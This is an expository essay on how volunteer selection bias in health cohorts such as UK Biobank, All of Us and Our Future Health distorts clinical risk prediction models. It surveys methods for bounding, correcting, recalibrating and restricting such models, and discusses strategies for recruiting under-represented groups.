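The last column adds up to 3,154, and dividing by the 12,700 volunteers gives an upper bound of 0.248. The true score of 0.129 is below this bound, whereas the weighted estimate of 0.094 was too low. But the bound is nearly twice the true score, because it is calculated as if everyone in B were tired when counting cases and nobody in B were tired when counting healthy people, which cannot both be true. A characteristic with a weaker link to illness would raise the bound much less.

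### Searching for the remaining selection variables

In practice, developers would not know in advance that tiredness mattered, so Liu and colleagues start with every characteristic in the cohort except the model's inputs and the outcome. They fit a participation model whose weights make the volunteers' averages match the population's. A characteristic that did not affect joining should get a coefficient near zero. They refit the model on 1,000 random resamples of the volunteers and keep the characteristics whose coefficients have 99.5% intervals that exclude zero.

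This search should find tiredness, because tired people are less common among B's volunteers than in B as a whole. Weighting by group alone would therefore leave average tiredness too low. The participation model can correct this only if it has a separate coefficient for tiredness.

In tests where Liu and colleagues had chosen the selection variables themselves, the search had an F2 score of 0.81 on All of Us data and 0.84 on artificial data. F2 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missing a variable more than wrongly including one.

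They also provide three checks on the method's assumptions. One compares the estimated chances of joining among volunteers with those in the population sample, since a large difference suggests that some kinds of people are nearly absent from the cohort. Another is the design effect, which is the number of volunteers divided by the effective sample size. A cautious user might distrust a result whose design effect is far above 10.

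In the third check, the developer sorts volunteers into bands by their estimated chance of joining. The developer then trains models on one band to predict each of the other characteristics from the selection variables, and tests them on the other bands. If the models do noticeably worse on the other bands, participation probably depends on something that the search missed. All three checks are indirect, because the developer has no full records for people who did not volunteer.

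### Tests with simulated and real selection

To test the bound, Liu and colleagues treated 255,612 All of Us participants as a complete population. They simulated selection that depended on characteristics such as age, income and insurance, trained models on the people selected, and calculated the true loss across the full population. They ran each of 30 prediction tasks 20 times and varied which selection variables the method could treat as known.

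When characteristics affected selection in combination, the bound was at or above the true loss in 97% of tasks, allowing for tiny shortfalls. The best alternative, weighting by the known variables alone, gave an estimate at or above the true loss in 82%. When each characteristic affected selection separately, the figures were 91% for the bound and 80% for the best alternative.

This comparison favours the bound because the alternatives estimate the loss itself, not an upper limit, and even an unbiased estimate would be too low about half the time. In the first set of tests, the alternatives were too low by 0.01 on average, while the bound was too high by 0.06. Weighting therefore gave the better single estimate, but the bound was better for a developer who mainly wants to avoid underestimating the loss.

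These figures are in log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what happened. A prediction of 50% always scores 0.69. In 5% of the tests, the bound exceeded the true loss by more than 0.17. Liu and colleagues kept only tasks in which the loss was at least 0.03 higher in the population than in the selected sample. For a task with a true increase of 0.03, the typical bound would imply an increase of 0.09. Because tasks with no increase were excluded, the experiments also cannot be used to estimate how often the bound would raise a false alarm about a model that works equally well in both groups.

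To test the bound on real selection, the researchers used MIMIC-IV, a dataset of more than 200,000 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They treated it as the selected sample and All of Us as the target population, with age, insurance and primary language as the possible known selection variables. They could calculate the true loss for models of high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes because both datasets contained the inputs and outcomes. For both models, the bound closely matched the true increase in loss and did much better than the alternatives. A third model predicted death within eight hours, which All of Us does not record, so they could not check that result.

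All of Us members are volunteers, although Liu and colleagues describe the program as nationally representative. Kambara and colleagues found that members are older and more often female than American adults in general, and Wang and colleagues found diabetes in 11.7% of the participants they studied, compared with 9.3% nationally. The "true" loss in the hospital test is therefore the loss among All of Us volunteers with suitable records.

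The test is still evidence that the bound can predict performance in a second dataset with different members, but it does not show how the hospital models would perform for Americans in general. The loss could be higher, because the general public differs more from hospital patients than All of Us members do, or lower, because a healthier population has fewer cases for the model to miss. The simulations do not have this problem because in them the 255,612 participants were the population by definition.

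### How the bound can fail

The bound can be too low if the cohort never recorded an important reason for joining. If the cohort in the example had no data on tiredness, the search would find nothing and φ would be 1 for everyone. The upper bound would then equal the ordinary weighted estimate of 0.094, well below the true value of 0.129.

The method also cannot account for participation that depends directly on the outcome, for example when someone sends in a photograph because their mole is bleeding and the dataset doesn't record the bleeding.

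Small samples and strong selection also make the bound less reliable. In artificial data with a population of 1,000, the average design effect was 50 under weaker selection and 69 under stronger selection. With a population of 100,000, it was 1.4 and 3.8. In the worst of these four settings, the bound exceeded the true loss by 0.07 on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.11, so a fair number of individual bounds were probably below the true loss. For instance, if a small cohort includes no tired people who fell ill, the calculation cannot determine how high the risk is for tired people.

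Most of the tests used yes-or-no variables, with measurements such as blood pressure divided into bands. To calculate φ, developers must estimate how common each combination of inputs and outcome is, which is difficult for continuous measurements. In a small experiment with inputs that followed a bell curve, the bound underestimated the loss about as much as the alternatives did. The method is not yet practical for models that use scans or months of watch readings. It also gives one figure for the whole population, and Liu and colleagues leave bounds for subgroups to future work.

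### Testing on the intended users

Developers can avoid these assumptions by testing the model on a random sample of the patients for whom doctors will use it. They need each patient's inputs and outcome, but they do not need to know why anyone joined the original cohort. For a model of five-year risk, they may be able to take the inputs from clinic records made five years ago instead of waiting five years for outcomes. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) recommends using local data for this, with inputs and outcomes defined as they were when the model was developed.

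Even a small sample of this kind can reveal a large error. Of 500 people chosen at random from group B, about 100 would fall ill, while the model predicts 56. The ratio of observed to predicted cases is 1.8, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 2.1.

The number of people needed to validate a model depends on how common the outcome is and how precise the result must be, as *How to develop, externally validate, and update multinomial prediction models* (2023) explains. In an example from *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025), a standard method gives a sample size of 1,056 people, and one that allows for uncertainty about the model's performance gives 1,181. These totals are for a whole validation study, so developers who want a reliable result for a subgroup have to calculate the number needed for that subgroup separately.

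For the ratio of observed to predicted cases, the 95% interval runs approximately from the ratio divided by k to the ratio multiplied by k, where

k = exp(1.96 × √((1 − p) / number of cases))

and p is the share of the subgroup who fall ill. Suppose p is 10% and the developer wants k to be 1.2, so that a perfectly calibrated model would have an interval of 0.83 to 1.20. The number of cases needed is

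0.9 × (1.96 / ln 1.2)² ≈ 104

That means about 1,040 people from the subgroup. With only 20 cases, the interval would run from 0.66 to 1.52, too wide to distinguish a well-calibrated model from one that predicts two-thirds of the cases.

If the subgroup makes up 5% of patients, a simple random sample would need about 20,800 people to include 1,040 of its members. It is much cheaper to sample the subgroup separately at a higher rate, then weight its members down when calculating results for all patients.

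## Adapting and recalibrating a model for the target population

If a test on the intended patients shows that a model's predicted risks are wrong, and it is too late to change the training cohort, developers can still adjust the predictions, retrain part of the model for the people it serves badly, or limit which patients doctors use it for.

### One correction for everyone

The cheapest adjustment needs a single outside figure, the share of the target population who have the outcome. It shifts the log-odds of every prediction by the same amount:

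corrected log-odds = predicted log-odds + (log-odds of the outcome in the population − log-odds of the outcome in the sample)

Suppose 12% of the volunteers fell ill, compared with 15% of the population. The odds of illness are 0.136 and 0.176, so the correction multiplies everyone's predicted odds by 1.29. This does not change the AUC, because people stay in the same order of predicted risk. A predicted risk of 10% has odds of 0.111, which become 0.144, a risk of 12.6%.

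Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, derive this correction from Bayes' rule for label shift. Under label shift, the disease is more common in one population than in the other, but people with the disease look the same in both, as do people without it. For a volunteer cohort, this means that joining depends only on the outcome.

The table shows the correction applied to three versions of the two-group example. The true risks are 10% in group A and 20% in group B.

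| Who joins | Predicted risk, A and B | Share of volunteers who fall ill | Corrected risk, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who fall ill half as likely to join, both groups | 5.3% and 11.1% | 8.1% | 10% and 20% |
| Fewer from B, whatever their future health | 10% and 20% | 12% | 12.6% and 24.4% |
| People who fall ill half as likely to join, B only | 10% and 11.1% | 10.2% | 14.7% and 16.2% |

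In the first version, label shift holds and the correction fixes both risk estimates. In the second, the model already accounted for the shortage of people from B, so the correction makes both estimates wrong. In the third, the average is about right after the correction, but the estimate for A is now much too high and the estimate for B is still too low.

Developers can avoid the second mistake by comparing the population's rate with the model's average prediction for the population, instead of with the rate among volunteers. That average is already 15%, so no correction is needed. The method requires knowing the mix of inputs in the population, and it does not fix the third version, where it gives about 14% for A and 16% for B.

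Van Amsterdam's reasoning about causes and effects implies that the simple correction suits models that diagnose a disease from its symptoms better than models that predict future illness. Some models fit neither description. For example, yellow fingers can help predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. If one population smokes more than another, the risk for given inputs and the inputs for a given outcome may both differ between them.

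Lu, Li and Evans (2025), in *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, tried the correction on five datasets from different countries, made up of patients with suspected dengue or other infections. The share of patients who had dengue ranged from 16% to 61% across the datasets. They trained models on age, white blood cell count and platelet count in one dataset and tested them in another. The correction improved the fit of the predicted risks in 20 of 28 pairings, so it failed fairly often even for a diagnostic model.

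Lu and colleagues took the true share of dengue patients from the test data. When they tried to estimate it without the diagnoses, none of their three methods was reliable, and one sometimes gave shares below 0% or above 100%. Developers therefore need a source for this figure, such as a disease registry.

### Recalibrating to population statistics

With more detailed statistics, developers can correct a model's predictions by different amounts for different groups of people. Kaptoge, Keene and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prediction of incident heart failure in individuals without prior cardiovascular disease*. They built SCORE2-HF, a model of heart failure risk, from data on 611,778 people in UK Biobank and 24 other cohorts, then adjusted it for four regions of Europe.

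For each region, sex and five-year age group, the researchers calculated the model's prediction for someone with average risk factors and compared it with the estimated rate of heart failure. They transformed the risks, fitted a straight line to these pairs, and used its intercept and slope to correct the model. The rates came from World Health Organization death statistics and the health records of more than 36 million people. The results differ greatly by region. A 70-year-old man who does not smoke and has no diabetes, high blood pressure or obesity has an average ten-year risk of 8% in the low-risk region and 30% in the very high-risk one.

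This method changes the overall level of risk but keeps the model's estimates of how much each risk factor matters. Kaptoge and colleagues assume that healthy volunteer bias lowers absolute risks but generally does not change relative risks. They cite the model's good ranking in three outside datasets, with a C-index (a version of the AUC for events that happen over time) of 0.83 to 0.87. In the largest dataset, English general practice records for 1.2 million people, predicted risks were also close to observed risks, though slightly too high for people under 70.

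That is good evidence for the model as a whole but weaker evidence for each risk factor. A wide range of ages makes it easier to rank people by risk, so a model can rank them well while giving another risk factor the wrong weight. The assumption may also fail for some characteristics, such as physical inactivity, whose link with death became much stronger when van Alten and colleagues weighted UK Biobank. SCORE2-HF does not use physical activity, but recalibrating a model that did would not correct such an error.

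### Recalibrating with local outcomes

A health service that has outcomes for its own patients can estimate the correction directly. It fits a logistic regression with the original model's log-odds as the only input:

new log-odds = α + β × original log-odds

The intercept α raises or lowers all the predicted risks. The slope β spreads them out if it is above 1 and pulls them together if it is below 1, which helps when the original ones were too extreme.

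In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) compared local recalibration with a shift that needed no local outcome data. They tested a publicly released model that detects eleven heart conditions from electrocardiograms on 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital. The model's average predicted risks ranged from 28% to 42%, but the conditions affected only 0.6% to 22.4% of patients. The model was just as badly calibrated on its own test data, so selection did not cause the miscalibration.

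Shifting the predictions based on how common each condition was in the training data removed most of the error. The average prediction was still about 11% for weakness of the heart's right side, which 5.8% of the patients had, and about 2.2% for fluid around the heart, which 0.6% had. Recalibrating on local outcomes brought the average prediction for every condition close to its true rate.

The patients whose data are used to recalibrate a model must belong to the target population. *Dynamically predicting renal failure after development of diabetes across biobanks* describes kidney failure models that researchers moved from one biobank to another and recalibrated to the second biobank's rates of kidney failure. The predicted risks then suit the second biobank's members, but if those members are healthier than a clinic's patients, the clinic would have to recalibrate the models again.

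A single recalibration intercept (α) and slope (β) cannot correct a model that is wrong only for some groups. Developers need to estimate a separate correction for each group and, as in validation, need roughly 100 cases per group for a reasonably precise estimate.

Many datasets fall short of this. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* gives the example of a kidney injury dataset with 20,413 patients, of whom 508 were Asian. A standard calculation put the minimum sample for developing a model at 511 people, and a random sample of that size would include about 13 Asian patients.

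Studies differ in whether they recalibrate models separately for subgroups. *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults* had data on 32,410 people but fitted one correction for everyone, to avoid overfitting. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* summarises a study by Barda and colleagues, who had more than a million people for each of two models. They recalibrated for subgroups of at least 5,000 people, defined by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. They checked the results on people held out from the same population, so their study does not show how well the corrections would work in another.

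A correction that works in one cohort may work less well in another, even within the same country. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* reports that recalibrating an American model improved its risk estimates for both sexes and every ethnic group in one Singapore cohort. In a second Singapore cohort, the recalibrated model also did better than the original, but some errors remained for Chinese men and women and for Malay women.

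### Transfer learning

Recalibration cannot help if a risk factor matters more in one group than in another and the model has learned only the majority's pattern. Developers could train a separate model for the smaller group, but that group may have too few cases. Transfer learning is a compromise in which developers train a model on the larger group and then continue training it on the smaller one.

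*Population-specific dementia risk prediction using deep transfer learning in diverse populations* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used this method on UK Biobank. Of the 490,031 members studied, 96.3% were White. Dementia developed in 7,745 White members but only 133 Black and 152 Asian members.

The researchers started with 282 possible predictors in 27 categories, such as blood tests, sleep and diet. They built a small neural network for each category and another network that weighted the categories for each person. They trained the whole system on White members, then made separate copies for Black and Asian members and continued training each copy on that group's data. This fine-tuning changed the parameters in smaller steps and gave extra weight to the rare dementia cases.

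The table shows the AUCs in people held out of training, with 95% confidence intervals. UKB-DRP is an earlier dementia model, also developed from UK Biobank data.

| Model | Black members | Asian members |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning | 0.903 (0.827–0.961) | 0.835 (0.763–0.894) |
| Trained on that group alone | 0.807 (0.709–0.896) | 0.745 (0.659–0.819) |
| UKB-DRP | 0.849 (0.763–0.922) | 0.827 (0.761–0.887) |

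Transfer learning raised the AUC by about 0.09 in both the Black and Asian groups compared with training on the group alone. The intervals are wide because a fifth of each group's cases is only about 27 Black and 30 Asian people. The gain over UKB-DRP was 0.054 for Black members and 0.008 for Asian members. UKB-DRP's training data may include some of the same people, which would make it look better than it is.

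The main comparison omits the most useful test, which is to apply the White members' model unchanged to the other two groups. Without that test, it is unclear whether the gain comes from the fine-tuning or simply from having 7,745 cases to learn from instead of 133. If the unchanged model did equally well, there would be little reason to fine-tune a separate version for each group.

Liang and colleagues used the neural network to choose predictors, but the score they offer doctors comes from ordinary regression models fitted to each group. For Black members, they had 43 predictors and 133 cases, or about three cases per predictor, so some estimates are likely to be unstable. One of the 43 predictors was longer mobile phone use, which appeared to protect against dementia. The researchers call this finding exploratory and say it needs replication.

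The researchers could match only 23 predictors in All of Us, so they refitted a smaller score in UK Biobank and tested that instead. In all three groups, people whom the score rated high-risk had more dementia than those it rated low-risk. But the median follow-up was 3.7 years, too short to check the predicted 5-, 10- and 15-year risks, and the researchers counted follow-up from enrolment without first establishing who was free of dementia. The test therefore supports the smaller score's ranking of people by risk, but it did not assess the score's calibration or the network.

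All of Us had 1,247 Black participants with dementia, more than nine times as many as UK Biobank, so it might be more useful for training such a model than for testing one. Fine-tuning on Black volunteers adapts a model to those volunteers, so if they are healthier than other Black people of the same age, the fine-tuned model will reflect their better health.

### Training for the worst-off group

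Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group has little influence on the result. Group distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

choose the model that minimises: max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains that this is the same as preparing for the least favourable mix of groups. Weighted training keeps the weights fixed, but this method adjusts them at each training step, giving more weight to groups with a high loss.

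The robust method can give poor predictions for a group whose outcomes are easier to predict. Suppose a model cannot use group as an input and must predict the same risk for everyone in the two-group example. Ordinary training on a random sample would predict 15%. The robust method predicts 20%, because B's loss is higher even when its predicted risk is correct. This is the true risk for B but double the true risk for A. If the people in B who fall ill tend not to volunteer, the method minimises the loss among B's volunteers, whose risk is 11.1%, rather than in B as a whole. The method also cannot improve predictions for a group with no volunteers.

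The method is harder to use when some groups are small. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) applies it to chest scans in which one group, women with squamous cell lung cancer, had five training examples. The method can put almost all the weight on one difficult group, so the paper adds a penalty that keeps the weights closer to equal. It also notes that the method needs strong regularisation to stop a model from memorising its smallest groups.

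### Predicting only for people who resemble the volunteers

Developers can instead leave the model unchanged and restrict which patients it is used for. The simplest way is a written rule, such as SCORE2-HF's limit to people over 40 with no cardiovascular disease. Chauhan and colleagues (2025) propose using a second model to estimate whether a patient resembles the people in the training data. The first model then predicts risk only for patients who do, and the rest go to a clinician without a prediction.

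One version, T-Net, uses separate neural networks for the two tasks. The other, MT-Net, uses one network with shared early layers, which helps when data are scarce. Both need the inputs, but not the outcomes, of people who were left out. Researchers have these inputs for patients who dropped out of a study, but for people who never joined, they would need a reference sample like those used for weighting.

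Chauhan and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on two real datasets from which they removed patients through simulated selection. The table shows how much worse a model that ignored selection performed on everyone than on selected patients alone. The last column gives the average gap between selected and unselected patients for three methods designed to correct the bias.

| Data | Average loss | Largest loss | Gap after correction |
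|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Over 7% | 22% | 43% to 56% |
| Covid-19 records from Mexico | 2% | Over 6% | 5% to 8% |
| US diabetes survey | 3% | Over 10% | 15% to 33% |

The artificial data are an extreme case. The researchers gave each simulated patient a yes-or-no trait calculated from the inputs and selected a patient only if the trait and the outcome differed. Selected patients with the trait were therefore healthy, and those without it were ill. This pattern was reversed among unselected patients, so a model trained on selected patients was bound to fail on unselected ones. Selection in the two real datasets depended only on the inputs, and the average losses there are probably a better guide.

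T-Net's AUC stayed within 0.002 of the ideal on the Covid-19 data and within 0.005 on the diabetes data. The correction methods were erratic, and some did worse than ignoring selection. Filling in the missing outcomes with estimates gave the worst results on all three datasets.

But these comparisons favour the new method. Chauhan and colleagues scored T-Net and MT-Net only on the patients those models accepted, but scored most of the competing models on all patients. T-Net also uses the same prediction network as the model that ignores selection, so the two predict the same risk for every accepted patient. T-Net's higher score comes entirely from leaving out the harder patients. To show a benefit, a study would have to include the outcomes of the rejected patients.

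Resembling the volunteers also does not guarantee a correct prediction. In the version of the two-group example where people who fall ill are half as likely to join, in both groups, 9.5% of A and 9% of B join. The filter would accept nearly everyone, and the model would give them all about half their true risk. Chauhan and colleagues assume that a patient's inputs explain selection, and the filter cannot detect selection that depends on anything else. A filter can also reject patients whose predictions are correct. In the version where fewer people from B join regardless of health, it would probably reject B, although the model's 20% risk for them is correct.

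### Who bears the cost of a refusal

The patients such a tool excludes will often belong to the groups that were least likely to volunteer. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that this could worsen existing inequalities if those groups are already disadvantaged. They argue that the alternatives are also bad, since using no tool deprives people it could help, and using it on everyone risks harmful decisions. They also think the excluded patients' care does not suffer, because those patients are referred to a clinician.

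This holds only if the clinician has time and does at least as well as the tool would have. Suppose there are 500 patients from A and 500 from B, with 50 cases in A and 100 in B. Clinicians alone find 60% of cases, while the tool finds 80% in A and 70% in B.

- With no tool, clinicians find 90 cases.
- If only A gets the tool, they find 100.
- If everyone gets it, they find 110.

Refusing to use the tool for B here means missing ten people, even though it works less well for B than for A. If the tool found only 50% of cases in B, refusing would save ten. The decision should therefore depend on how the tool compares with the care those patients would otherwise get, which developers cannot measure without outcomes for similar patients.

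Withholding predictions for some patients may also prolong the lack of data on them. If a clinic records predictions and outcomes only for patients who get a prediction from the tool, developers will have no more data on the others when they build the next version. Clinics can avoid this by running the model for the other patients too, without showing doctors the results, and tracking what happens to those patients.

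## Deciding whom to recruit and lowering the barriers to joining

Developers can adjust a finished model better when they have data on the people its cohort missed, and the surest way to get that data is to recruit more of those people into the next cohort. Its organisers first have to decide how closely it should resemble the population, which epidemiologists have disagreed about for decades.

### Whether a study should be representative

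Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013), in *Why representativeness should be avoided*, argue that scientific studies should not aim to be representative at all. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

- Science aims at general statements about nature, such as that smoking causes lung cancer.
- A representative sample supports only particular statements, such as how many adults in one country smoked in one year.
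- Researchers reach general statements by comparing people who differ in the suspected cause while controlling for other explanations. Unusual subjects often suit this better, and immunologists deliberately choose very unrepresentative hamsters.
- Representative sampling therefore does not help a scientific study reach its goal, and it can make good comparisons harder.

Those who argue against requiring representative samples still accept them for opinion polls and for describing the health of a specific population. UK Biobank, which benefits from this argument, helped to fund Gallacher's work. The dispute also led two advisers to the US National Children's Study to resign when its organisers changed the design, which had called for a nationally representative sample.

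Most of the invited replies agreed with the main point. Elwood (2013), in *On representativeness*, observes that doctors rely on trials done years earlier in other countries, and that biologists apply findings from fruit flies to humans. In his view, a comparison has to be valid for the people studied before it is worth asking whether it holds for others. He thinks UK Biobank can meet its aims through valid comparisons among its volunteers. But he calls representativeness critical for studies that measure how often something happens.

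Ebrahim and Davey Smith (2013) are less willing to agree, objecting that volunteering can distort the comparisons themselves. They give the example of an American Cancer Society cohort in which heavy drinkers had fewer strokes. This is surprising because alcohol raises blood pressure, a major cause of stroke. They attribute the result to differences between heavy drinkers who volunteer for a health study and other heavy drinkers. Those who volunteer may not smoke, and may exercise hard and have more money, whereas volunteers who drink little are closer to typical.

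The two sides also disagree about how large such distortions are. Richiardi, Pizzi and Pearce, in another reply, argued that the distortions are usually weak, citing a birth cohort that recruited over the internet. Ebrahim and Davey Smith answered that the cohort's results were too uncertain to rule out a bias as large as a relative risk of 1.2, about the size of a widely reported link between red meat and death. The later finding that some associations in UK Biobank have the opposite sign in census data supports Ebrahim and Davey Smith.

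Chiolero proposes asking about transportability instead of representativeness. Transportability is whether a finding or model from one population can be applied to another, and with what adjustment. Researchers name the target population, identify the characteristics that change the size of the quantity they are estimating, and measure those characteristics from the start so that they can adjust for differences between the cohort and the target population. Transportability is a matter of degree and belongs to a finding, so one result from a cohort may apply well elsewhere and another badly. A random sample does not guarantee transportability, because many of the people invited may refuse and the target population may differ from the one sampled.

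Comparisons within a dataset can generalize to the population as poorly as its averages. The Facebook vaccination survey that overestimated uptake also tracked changes over time poorly, and its ranking of the states agreed only weakly with the official ranking.

### What survives when the product is a predicted risk

A predicted risk is a statement about a particular population, so the argument that the goal of science is to make general statements does not apply to it. It is close to the kind of description for which even Rothman and colleagues accept representative samples.

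A cause can also work the same way in different populations but produce different risks because, as Nohr and Olsen (2013) point out, its importance depends on which other causes are present. Suppose a gene variant raises the ten-year risk of a lung disease to 25% in smokers but leaves it at 1% in non-smokers. If 40% of carriers smoke, their average risk is 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 1% = 10.6%, but if only 10% smoke, it is 3.4%.

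This is covariate shift again, so a model that is correct in the first population needs smoking as an input to be correct in the second. Developers therefore need a cohort that includes both smokers and non-smokers, records who smokes, and has volunteers who are typical of each group, but the proportion of smokers doesn't have to be right. The heavy drinkers in the American Cancer Society cohort, for example, are not typical of heavy drinkers in general.

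The argument about controlling for other explanations is weaker here, because a prediction model does not have to establish causes. The reply about small biases is weaker too. A bias that turns a relative risk of 1.0 into 1.2 could produce a false discovery about red meat, but it would only change a predicted risk of 5% to 6%. An error in the overall level of risk would usually do more damage.

One of Rothman and colleagues' arguments applies almost unchanged to prediction. In their rebuttal to the replies, they accept that studies have often left out women, children and minorities, but say that researchers can correct this more efficiently by oversampling those groups than by drawing a representative sample. They defended a similar view in *Representativeness is not helpful in studying heterogeneity of effects across subgroups* (2014).

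### Enough people in a small group

A cohort that mirrors the population has few members of any small group. Suppose organisers can afford to recruit 10,000 people, one group makes up 3% of the population, and 10% of people in every group will develop the disease within five years. The table compares recruiting 300 people from the small group, in proportion to its share of the population, with recruiting 1,040. It gives the 95% interval for the ratio of observed to predicted cases if the model is perfectly calibrated, using the same formula as for validation samples.

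| Recruitment | People from the small group | Cases among them | Interval, small group | Interval, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 300 | 30 | 0.71 to 1.40 | 0.94 to 1.06 |
| Oversampled | 1,040 | 104 | 0.83 to 1.20 | 0.94 to 1.06 |

With 30 cases, developers could easily fail to notice that a model underestimates the group's risk by a quarter. Oversampling narrows the interval considerably, with almost no disadvantage to everyone else. Without oversampling, the organisers would have to recruit about 34,700 people to get 1,040 members of the group.

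The oversampled cohort no longer matches the population, so analysts have to weight it when they estimate an overall rate. Each member of the small group gets a weight of 3% / 10.4% = 0.29, and everyone else gets 1.08. Weighting reduces the effective sample size to about 9,450, a loss of less than 6%.

Studying groups separately, with enough people in each, can also reveal patterns that a pooled sample hides. *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* mentions this as a reason to study several unrepresentative samples, such as one for each age group.

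Oversampling is more expensive when the group is reluctant to join. At the response rates Fry and colleagues found for UK Biobank, recruiting 1,000 volunteers takes about 12,000 invitations in the least deprived areas and 32,000 in the most deprived. Sending more letters recruits more people from deprived areas, but only the kind of people who answer such letters. To recruit people there who don't, organisers have to change what they offer or how they ask.

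### Owned and supplied Fitbits in All of Us

All of Us already had data from participants who owned Fitbits when it began offering free devices to selected participants in 2021, through a study called Wearables Enhancing All of Us Research (WEAR). The number of recipients grew slowly until the programme relaxed the eligibility rules and began large-scale recruitment in spring 2023. *The All of Us Research Program’s wearables dataset* compares the participants who owned Fitbits with those who received devices through WEAR.

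| | Own Fitbit (32,035) | Supplied Fitbit (22,474) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 77.3% | 55.1% |
| Black | 5.5% | 9.7% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 4.4% | 10.9% |
| Household income $10,000 to $25,000 | 6.1% | 15.2% |
| Aged 75 or over | 2.9% | 10.3% |
| Serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs | 7.7% | 15.8% |
| Inadequate access to health care | 32.8% | 43.4% |
| Median daily steps | 6,867 | 5,797 |

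The free devices brought in people the programme would otherwise have had much less data on, especially older and disabled people. The programme now has 3,431 recipients with serious difficulty walking, compared with 2,179 device owners. The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain came from removing the cost of a device, because the programme also chose whom to invite.

The recipients took about 1,070 fewer steps a day than the owners. The published medians are unadjusted, and the recipients were older on average (53.1 years against 48.9), but age seems to explain only a small part of the gap. If the owners had the recipients' age mix, their typical count would fall only to about 6,680, based on the medians for each age group. Among people aged 55 to 64, the gap was wider than overall, with owners at 7,140 steps and recipients at 5,480.

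Race does not explain the gap either. White owners took nearly 1,500 more steps than White recipients (6,898 versus 5,413), so the free devices brought in less active White participants as well as people from other ethnic groups. Disability and income may account for some of the difference, though the paper does not test this.

Training a model on the owners alone would skew its baseline for normal activity. A quarter of owners took fewer than 4,929 steps a day. A developer who used that figure as the threshold for unusually low activity would flag roughly four in ten recipients, assuming step counts are spread fairly evenly between the published quartiles. Some of those recipients do have health problems that limit their walking, but the threshold would reflect what is unusual among people who buy Fitbits.

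Free devices did not make the dataset representative. The recipients had volunteered for All of Us, accepted a further invitation and worn the device enough to be included in the analysis. About 56% had a college degree, compared with the 46% that Kambara and colleagues found in All of Us as a whole and 33% of American adults. With both groups combined, 7.2% of people in the wearables data are Black, compared with 21% of those enrolled in the programme when Yadav and colleagues analysed it.

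### Addresses, clinics, payment and practical help

Researchers who draw addresses at random can invite people who would never have looked for a study and who may have no clinic or internet connection. American Life in Realtime recruited this way and gave every participant a device, and its Covid-19 model kept its accuracy on outside data. Random invitations still produce a volunteer sample if few people accept, so most of the budget has to go to repeated contact, equipment and payments to participants.

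Paying participants is easily affordable in a small study but not in a very large one. The panel behind American Life in Realtime pays $20 per half-hour. At that rate, a 35-minute questionnaire costs about $24,000 for 1,038 people. Our Future Health, a British cohort, has a questionnaire of the same length, which 1.86 million people had completed by June 2025. Paying them all at that rate would cost about $43 million. Organisers of a large cohort could pay only the groups that rarely join, but they would have to explain to everyone else why they get nothing.

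A fixed payment is worth more to someone on a low income, so it should change who joins as well as how many people do. The app studies that Pratap and colleagues pooled cannot show whether it does, because the only one that paid its participants differed from the rest in other ways.

Recruiting through clinics also has advantages and problems. In two of those app studies, patients referred by their own clinician stayed much longer than people who had found the study themselves. But this method reaches only patients of the clinics that take part. Fitbit data in All of Us, including the data from supplied devices, come disproportionately from states such as California, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and Illinois, where the programme has large health care partners. Clinics also have more chances to recruit patients who visit often, which probably helps to explain why patients who joined the UCLA biobank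 had nearly twice as many visits as those who did not.

A free device is not enough if people struggle with the rest of the study. In the long COVID study in San Diego, patients who preferred Spanish were less likely to give enough data, although everyone had the same free Fitbit. Help in the participant's own language might have narrowed that gap, but the study did not compare patients with and without it. Similarly, supplying a tablet and an internet connection lets offline households take part, but people who are offline may also be older, poorer or less interested in research.

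Organisers could measure these effects during ordinary recruitment. For example, they could send 20,000 letters to one deprived district, offer payment in a random half of them, and compare how many people join from each half and how healthy they are. Comparing health matters because an offer could double the response without bringing in people in worse health, which would reduce sampling error but not healthy volunteer bias.

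### Our Future Health

Our Future Health aims to recruit five million adults in the United Kingdom, about a tenth of the adult population. It opened in October 2022 and had 2.46 million consenting participants by June 2025. It sends invitation letters to people who live near a new appointment centre, typically within five miles, but any adult can join without one (Cook, Adams and colleagues, 2025, *Cohort Profile*). Participants fill in a questionnaire online, then attend a 15-minute appointment for measurements and a blood sample.

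Our Future Health tried to reach under-represented groups by starting recruitment in parts of England with high deprivation and the greatest ethnic diversity, including Greater Manchester and the West Midlands, according to its *Programme design and recruitment*. Since July 2023 it has also recruited through the blood donation service, whose donors must be reasonably healthy.

The response rate was still low, at an estimated 4.5% of the people and households who received letters, compared with 5.5% of those invited to UK Biobank. The table shows the mix of people who had consented by June 2025 and of those who had completed the questionnaire and given a usable blood sample.

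| | Consented | Questionnaire and blood sample | UK adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most deprived fifth of areas | 13.1% | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| Least deprived fifth of areas | 26.5% | 29.2% | 20.0% |
| Aged 18–29 | 10.0% | 7.5% | 18.7% |
| Aged 60–69 | 20.8% | 24.8% | 13.7% |

About 48% of people who consented in the most deprived areas had completed both steps, compared with 63% in the least deprived. Some may have finished since, because the programme follows up people who miss a step. But starting in deprived areas evidently did not remove the difference in who responds, and the appointment widened it. Developers who need blood results will have a less representative sample than those who use only the questionnaire.

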